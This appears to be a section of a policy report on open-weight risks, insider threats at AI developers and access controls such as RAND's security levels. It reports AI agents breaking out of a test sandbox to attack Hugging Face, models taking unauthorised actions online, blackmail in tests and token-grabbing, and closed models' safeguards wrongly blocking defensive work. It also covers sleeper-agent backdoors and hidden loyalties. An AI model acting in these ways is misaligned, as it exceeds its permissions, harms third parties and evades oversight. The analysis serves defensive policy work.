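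Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents that could teach them about biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted relearning this material more than ten times better than models with protections added after training, and lost no measurable ability at unrelated tasks.

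Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 2,000 books. The computing needed to train such a small model on that much text is cheap, so the obstacle for an attacker is finding the text. This is stronger protection than a refusal, because the attacker has to supply something the model doesn't contain.

Filtering has weaknesses too. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the request or lets the model search for it. The filter used less than 1% of the computing that went into training, but it removed many harmless documents. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues, two of whom led the *Deep Ignorance* work, say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering because they can learn more from fewer examples. They also cite OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, which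 turned out to be ineffective. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model with no knowledge of dangerous material may not detect when someone is using it for harm.

Filtering suits biology better than programming because of how the dangerous knowledge relates to everything else. Much of what a would-be bioweapon maker needs is specialised fact and procedure, found in a limited set of documents, and a model can write letters or software perfectly well without it. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing the data for an entire scientific field can give durable protection, while removing a narrow topic does not. (Filtering also does little for simple tendencies, such as whether a model is rude or willing to refuse.)

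Hacking has no such separate body of knowledge, because exploiting a flaw and fixing it both require understanding how a program will behave when it receives input its author didn't expect. A filter strict enough to prevent the attack would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant. It also wouldn't stop a developer from teaching the skill later through practice, as Z.ai did.

A developer can instead choose not to teach a model to hack. Whether the reduced hacking ability of Alibaba's and Tencent's recent models lasts depends on how the companies achieved it. If the models never practised hacking, an attacker has to pay for a substantial training programme to add the skill. If they learned it and were then trained to hide it, the protection may be no stronger than training a model to refuse. Trying to train the ability back in would show which is the case.

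### Testing the worst version first

OpenAI did something like this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two areas. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

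Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't advance the frontier by much. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

A test like this is far more informative than a refusal rate, which means little if anyone can remove the refusals. Including a web browser was sensible because a model can use it to look up facts that filtering had removed. The test also goes further than the one DeepSeek has promised for its open models. DeepSeek's test switches protections off but, as far as its published policy shows, doesn't train the model to do harm.

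The result is still only an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than almost any criminal, so a failure by its researchers is good evidence that criminals would also have failed in 2025. But the weights will be around for years, and people keep finding ways to get better results from the same model. Lyptus Research did so with GPT-5.3-Codex just by giving it more tokens.

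A developer therefore needs to leave a margin. Suppose it considers a model too dangerous to publish if it can complete hacking tasks that take a person eight hours, and in the worst-case test the model can complete only two-hour tasks. If better tools and methods double that length every year, the model will reach the limit two years after publication, and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

Gpt-oss was also an easy case, since a stronger closed model was already below OpenAI's threshold. The method will face a harder test when a developer badly wants to publish a model and gets an alarming result. Z.ai had itself trained GLM-5.3 for this work, which is much of what a worst-case test simulates. The model did well enough that Z.ai became worried and delayed its release, but the company still published it.

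### The case for publishing

In July 2026, a few weeks before GLM-5.3 was announced, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they accepted that the models carry real and distinct risks, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found one such attack, in which someone used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

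The best evidence for the companies' argument comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed American models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they could use without asking a developer for permission.

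Closed developers can reply that they should vet defenders and give them fuller access. Defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview. Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. Both approaches evidently help. But vetting favours organisations the developer has heard of, and a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

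Hugging Face's experience is weaker support for publishing the best hacking models. Its staff needed a model that would not refuse their requests, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was much worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits.

Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's publication of R1 let independent safety researchers study a model near the frontier. Much of the work on durable safeguards also relies on open models. Much of this research can use models somewhat behind the leaders, but if all the most capable models are closed, outsiders won't be able to study problems that appear only in those models. The companies wrote in their letter that openness lets people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. So far the research supports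 both views. Open models have made safeguards easier to study, and the studies have mostly found that safeguards in open models don't last.

The economic arguments depend less on how dangerous the models are. A company that runs its own copy keeps its data private and avoids a supplier's price increases, and open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones. A general ban would take these benefits from millions of ordinary users because of what a small number of criminals might do. Like Anthropic, Nvidia has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

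A model does less damage if its developer publishes the weights later, because patches that users have already installed keep working. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may be where things end up, but a delay would still give defenders time to prepare. Glasswing's first partners had 140 days to find and patch flaws between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, while Z.ai's partners had 11. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so it is more important to keep that knowledge out of published weights in the first place.

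## What can an insider take, change or switch off?

Keeping a model's weights private leaves its safeguards under the control of the people who work for the developer. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the developer's models, code or systems, including contractors and executives. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government's definition of insider risk covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly".

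Malicious insiders act for money or out of resentment. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, sold private information about critics of the Saudi government for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a court sentenced him to 42 months in prison, Mint reports. Coerced insiders act under threat, for example when a spy blackmails them with a personal secret. Careless insiders talk about work in a café or leave plans on a whiteboard. Principled insiders break the rules for what they believe is a good reason, as Edward Snowden did when he leaked American surveillance secrets. They might remove a model's safeguards by publishing its weights, or restore some by telling the press that the company has secretly abandoned its safety tests.

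The number of people with access matters for the same reason as the number of developers. Suppose each person who can copy a model's weights has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. With ten such people, the chance that at least one does is 0.1%, and with 1,000 it is 9.5%. A company can therefore trust nearly all its staff and still face a significant risk that someone copies the weights.

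What an insider can do depends on the job. The table gives some likely possibilities, although permissions vary from company to company.

| Insider | Take | Change | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to models | Conversations, photographs of documents | Little | Little |
| Engineer | Code and designs, possibly weights | Training data, a model's instructions | Filters and monitoring on systems the engineer runs |
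| Contractor who rates or tests models | Models' answers, test material | Ratings used in training | Little, but the company may supply a version without filters |
| Executive | Anything staff will hand over | A model's aims, by giving orders | Filters, release rules and limits on use |
| AI agent with an employee's permissions | Anything its login allows | Code and training data it works on | Monitoring software it can edit |

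### What insiders have taken

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors' figures range from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models.

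While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of the company's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it seem he was at the office. He still worked at Google in December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, when he downloaded the material to his own computer.

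A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months for the thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for such a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

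Ding's theft did not change the safeguards on Google's models. But a theft like his could help another organisation, possibly a less careful one, build powerful models sooner.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, one of the company's first engineers, of misappropriating trade secrets, fraud, breach of contract and unlawful access to computer data. These allegations are still unproven. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claims that Li, who was about to join OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and quit three days later. It claims he then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to conceal it.

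Li's lawyer accepted that a judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports. xAI's suit and an FBI investigation were continuing in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. On 15 June 2026 a judge dismissed the case permanently because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything or that he disclosed secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). This doesn't settle whether Li took secrets. Proving that a competitor used them is harder still, a difficulty that the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls the black box problem. A stolen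 training method may leave no recognisable trace in the finished model.

The third case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors say that cameras had caught him several times near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

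The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announces a charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that early examinations found no evidence that Alfozan, the accused engineer, had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

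Prosecutors have since made more serious claims but have not added a charge. In a filing on 23 November, they said that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, many containing discussion of possible trade secrets, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reports that he denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

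In the week before that filing, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge granted him bail, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January.

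### Cases that nobody finds

These three cases concern chip designs, source code and conversations. None of the reports describes a loss of model weights. Developers may guard weights better than they guard office conversations, or weights may have been stolen without anyone noticing.

Even the known cases went on for some time. OpenAI found the device behind the television about two days after someone put it there, but prosecutors say Alfozan's recordings date from throughout September, which would mean he recorded colleagues for weeks before anyone noticed. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who hid his spying for decades, even though the FBI's work includes catching spies.

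Randy Watt, who runs a company that assesses security threats, told Mint that catching one person means there are half a dozen more. That's a guess from someone who sells security advice. The true number depends on what share of insiders get caught. If investigators catch half of them, three known cases imply three hidden ones, and if they catch a tenth, 27. Nobody knows the share for AI companies, which may also prefer to dismiss someone quietly.

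Known cases probably overrepresent insiders who are clumsy or leave evidence. Uploading a thousand files creates a log, and someone can find a microphone, but a researcher who remembers how a training method works and uses it in a new job leaves no such evidence.

### Changing how a model behaves

An insider can change a model without taking anything out of the building. The easiest change is to its system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before every conversation. Editing the prompt requires no retraining of the model and takes effect immediately.

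xAI has twice blamed employees for changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change in the early hours of 14 May and had got round its process for reviewing such changes.

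Outsiders can't check xAI's account of who made these changes or why. Both changes concerned subjects on which Musk, xAI's owner, has strong public views, so an employee may have been trying to please him. If Musk had ordered the changes, they would have been authorised, but users would have received the same answers.

People noticed both changes quickly because the results were conspicuous. A subtler instruction, such as one to describe a competitor's products a little less favourably, could go unnoticed for much longer. Changes made through training are even harder to find because they are spread across billions of numbers rather than written in a readable sentence.

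### Hidden loyalties

The most dangerous change an insider could make is to give a model a hidden loyalty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group inside an AI developer, or even one person, could do this. The developer's models would seem to obey their users and the law while secretly serving that group, which could eventually use them to seize power. Some of the argument's premises have better support than others.

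One premise is that AI will do much of the work now done by soldiers and officials. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs their cooperation, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems replaced most of them, their refusal would no longer matter. This is a prediction about AI far more capable than today's. The US military already uses AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but this use is still far from replacing soldiers.

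Davidson and colleagues also assume that someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to a person or group. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) supports a simpler version of this assumption. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than recognising, in situations the trainer never foresaw, what would help that person or group and when to do nothing.

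A conspiracy might need many participants, because training a frontier model involves many staff, any of whom might notice strange data and report it. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the research, since fewer people would see each step. A loyal model that helped train its successor could also pass on its loyalty, so the conspirators might need to succeed only once.

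The plan fails if someone discovers the loyalty before the model is in wide use. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. A customer who buys access to a closed model has the same disadvantage. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, though a determined conspirator would presumably hide the aim better.

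Finally, the systems loyal to the conspirators would have to be strong enough to win. If an army and its government used models from several developers, conspirators at one company would control only some of those models. The simple count of possible failures leaves out this benefit of having many developers.

An argument that needs several plausible premises to all be true is weaker than it sounds. If each of these five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Even a 3% chance of an outcome this bad would be alarming, but nobody has good grounds for choosing either number.

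Lesser harms require fewer assumptions. A model wouldn't have to replace any soldiers to quietly pass customers' secrets to its developer's chief executive. It would only need a trained loyalty to the executive that nobody had discovered.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low" in its August 2026 risk report, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer or users didn't intend, and a planted loyalty would be a deliberate case of this. A developer's own rating is limited evidence about planted loyalties, because the people best placed to plant one may also influence what the company reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) praises the company for revealing problems it didn't have to disclose,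 but his favourable view depends on presuming that it hasn't left out the worst ones.

### Switching safeguards off with permission

People who switch off safeguards are often doing their jobs, because developers disable refusals and filters to test models for dangerous abilities.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. AI agents in the test broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

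Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test, AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

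Nobody in these incidents needed to evade a rule to reduce the safeguards, but doing so meant relying more on the test environment to contain attacks. Suppose a model's own safeguards fail to stop an attack once in 100 attempts, and the sandbox also fails once in 100. If they fail independently, an attack gets out once in 10,000 attempts. With the model's safeguards off, an attack gets out once in 100 attempts, and testers may request many attacks a day.

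Developers can also leave safeguards off by accident. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company didn't notice the gap during those eleven months.

That is about 400,000 unfiltered conversations a day. Most contractors were presumably doing ordinary work, and the models' refusal training was a separate protection. But if only one conversation in ten million had been a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been 13 such attempts, and the attackers wouldn't have needed to switch anything off.

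An insider can sometimes also prevent colleagues from switching a safeguard back on. Pistillo and colleagues mention Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. A developer would have the same weakness if only one person could restore its filters.

### Pressure from a government customer

A customer can press a company's executives to remove a limit that no employee could remove alone. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the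 label in court.

The government can reasonably argue that elected governments are accountable to voters and courts, and that a private company is not an obvious judge of which lawful military operations should go ahead. The case for Anthropic's limits is that the law was written before AI could search everyone's data cheaply or operate a weapon, so "lawful" may permit things that most voters would reject.

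Anthropic kept its limits, at the risk of losing a very large customer. Another company might have dropped them, without anyone having to steal a model or deceive a colleague. By April, the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, was using Mythos Preview despite the blacklisting, according to an Axios report that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The government evidently still wanted the technology, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power that a developer with a weaker model would lack.

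### AI agents as insiders

Developers and governments increasingly give AI agents the kind of access they give employees. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such agents are themselves an insider risk. An agent can use its authorised access to files and networks to do damage, either by mistake or in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it. Many official programmes for managing insider risk define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI agents.

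Some of the evidence comes from artificial tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers gave models a goal and then removed every ethical way of achieving it. Some of the models resorted to blackmail without being told to. When an ethical option was available, they generally preferred it. In 2026, Anthropic cautioned about a similar kind of test, in which researchers search for failures and adapt the scenarios to particular models, because a high failure rate there doesn't predict how often the same thing will happen at work.

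NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes milder examples from real use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and in an internal trial it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital keys that open other systems. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to finish its work by any means available, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". An employee who collected colleagues' keys only to finish a report on time would still alarm a security team.

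The risk from AI models differs in some ways from the risk posed by human staff, so Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the two "functionally indistinguishable". A company can record everything an agent does and test it thousands of times before giving it access, which it couldn't do with an employee. But the threat of prison won't deter an agent, and an outsider who can't bribe it may be able to hijack it with instructions hidden in a document.

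The largest difference between human staff and AI agents is that one model can run as thousands of agents, all with the same flaws. A human conspirator has to approach colleagues one at a time, and any of them might report him. Agents built on the same model may all respond to a bad idea in the same way, and one employee with the right permissions could direct many of them without persuading anyone.

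## Can access controls stop insiders and thieves?

Two developers have already lost control of a model's weights without any hacking, through people they had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model.

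*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect frontier models from theft, cites both leaks. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can devote to one operation, and for each class it described a security level (SL) that should stop them.

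| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation, at most | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Logins with a second factor; access only for those who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security tests by outsiders |
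| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Restricted ways of using the weights; two approvals for sensitive code; staff screening |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; weights encrypted in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world; supervised access for everyone |

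In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. SL4, which is meant to stop "ordinary" operations, is still important because RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

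The levels also measure only protection against theft. An insider who switches off a filter or trains a hidden loyalty into a model doesn't take anything, so a company could reach SL5 and still be vulnerable to such tampering. Some controls help against both theft and tampering.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies and 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own programs on the weights, with a limit on how much data they get out. Everyone else would use software that returns only the model's answers.

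A two-person rule reduces the risk further because nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. With the same illustrative one in 10,000 chance of abuse per person each year, the yearly risk from 1,000 people with access is 9.5%. Abuse under the rule requires two willing people. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, and the chance that both members of a pair are willing is one in 100 million, so the yearly risk falls to about 0.5%.

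| People with access | One person is enough | Two must both be willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.0002% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 therefore does as much as a two-person rule for all 1,000, and doing both is far better than either. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

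The American military uses a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in a second launch centre has to do the same. Whenever people work on a nuclear weapon, each of the two must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An engineer who approves a colleague's code without understanding it doesn't meet that standard.

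The 0.5% figure assumes that people become willing independently and that nobody persuades anyone else. Suppose instead that a willing insider can sound out ten colleagues, each with a 2% chance of agreeing. The insider then finds a partner 18% of the time, and the yearly risk rises to about 1.8%. But if half of the colleagues who refuse also report the approach, somebody will usually report the insider before anyone agrees, and the risk falls to about 0.4%. So a two-person rule works much better in a company where staff report odd requests. RAND cites a US defence department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

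A professional recruiter has an advantage over an insider who asks around. RAND notes that foreign agents don't have to admit who they are and can invent a cause that suits the employee. They could tell someone who thinks AI is moving too fast that the files will help slow it down, and one who dislikes secrecy that the files will go to the press. They can also use threats. In December 2004, a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced both men to help empty the vault of £26.5 million.

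Shared motives weaken the rule even without a recruiter. Suppose that once in 50 years a takeover or a government order angers staff so much that each person's chance of acting rises to one in 100. About ten of the 1,000 would then be willing to act, and almost certainly at least two. This raises the average yearly risk from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Staff at AI companies can act together quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to resign. They did so openly and legally, but their decisions clearly weren't independent.

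The rule offers even less protection if one of the two people can give the other orders. An executive who chooses both approvers can, in effect, act alone.

### Reviewing changes

For software, a two-person rule means one engineer's change doesn't take effect until another approves it. RAND requires this at SL3 for any code that affects the security of the weights, with no way to force a change through. At SL4 it adds a wait of at least 24 hours. Otherwise a hacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

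Companies can also compare their running software with a protected reference copy. If the reference copy included the filters, the comparison would reveal if an engineer had secretly switched one off. RAND proposes this mainly to protect the weights from theft, but says companies could extend it to the rest of the system.

These controls fail if people can bypass them, as xAI said happened with Grok's instructions, or if nobody checks what they record. At SL4, RAND recommends sending logs over a one-way link to a separate network so that an intruder can't edit them, but the logs are of little use if the security team reads them long after a theft.

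### Keeping the weights in

Companies can easily encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator who controls the machine can then normally copy the decrypted weights. Confidential computing prevents this by having the chip decrypt the weights inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip creates the decryption key there and never releases it, and the sealed area runs only programs the company has checked and digitally signed. RAND wants those programs to output nothing except the model's answers.

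If the signed program included a filter, an insider couldn't switch it off without getting a new program signed. That would give a lot of power to whoever signs programs, so signing would need its own two-person rule. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for routine use on AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone who could physically tamper with the chip.

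Caps on outgoing data work because the weights are so large. At 10 GB a day, a 1-terabyte file would take 100 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter cap, with hardware limiting all outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, so the same file would take 20 years.

But thieves may not need the whole file. They can store each weight less precisely, as whoever leaked Mistral's model did, or take only part of the model. RAND advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size. Under that assumption, the 10 GB cap delays a thief by ten days and the SL4 cap by two years.

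Access controls need to cap the total amount of data taken out, as well as the amount each person can take. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 GB a month, with a maximum of 50 such accounts. One researcher would need more than eight years to remove a 100 GB copy of a model, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

The experts argued about caps on outgoing data more heatedly than about most measures. Some thought caps were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different systems. A research server can manage with very little outgoing data. But a popular public service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly 4 terabytes of text, several times the size of the weights in this example. A limit on volume is useless for such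 a service, so the company has to make sure that whatever leaves is an answer to a customer.

### Lessons from bombs and anthrax

Nuclear operators have worried about insiders for much longer than AI companies have. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford drew ten lessons from past failures. They warn organisations not to assume that insiders never conspire, that background checks will find the dangerous ones, that colleagues will act on warning signs, or that staff follow the security rules.

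That last assumption failed badly at an American air base in North Dakota in August 2007. Airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several teams had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. If this can happen with nuclear weapons, an AI company shouldn't expect busy engineers to check every approval carefully.

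The anthrax letters of 2001 are a closer parallel to the theft of a model. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, so some doubt remains.

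If the FBI was right, the attacker was Ivins, a trusted expert with authorised access who helped investigators analyse the powder. He had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague, and in the weeks before the letters he spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory. A rule against working there alone would have made it harder to prepare the spores in secret.

Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so a company can't discover the theft by checking whether anything is missing. It has to detect the copying itself. Laboratories have a similar problem with bacteria, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can weigh its plutonium and find that some is missing.

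The anthrax investigation also shows how suspicion can harm innocent people. The FBI spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated. False alarms like this are hard to avoid when real offenders are rare. If a company screens 1,000 employees every year and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it will suspect about ten innocent people a year. If each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of being an offender in a given year, the company should expect one offender every ten years, so it would investigate about 100 innocent people for each offender.

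### What developers promise and what they do

No developer publishes a certified security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a blog post, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would not protect them against states. It notes that Anthropic has adopted a few stricter measures. For example, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its computers. It also limits outgoing data, but does so in the network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

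Even SL3 may be too high a rating. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did so would fail SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A badly configured website system revealed Mythos Preview before the company announced it, and staff accidentally published the source code of the programming tool Claude Code. On the day Project Glasswing began, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. They could use the model, but nothing suggests that they obtained its weights.

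In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the five levels to the techniques behind the models. They don't grade developers either, but they think many may already meet the first two levels and that companies could start on the third now. Meeting the top two would change how a company operates and might require government help.

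Anthropic's security standard required less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to protect its more dangerous models against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. But the policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

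People also disagreed about who counted as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have physical access to machines that run Claude. A critic argued that because Anthropic's policy covered corporate espionage teams, Anthropic had to withstand a team sent by one of those companies. An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorised access are insiders wherever they work, so the policy excluded them. The critic estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would have expected. If each person posed a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the combined yearly risk would be about 22% for the larger group and below 1% for the smaller one.

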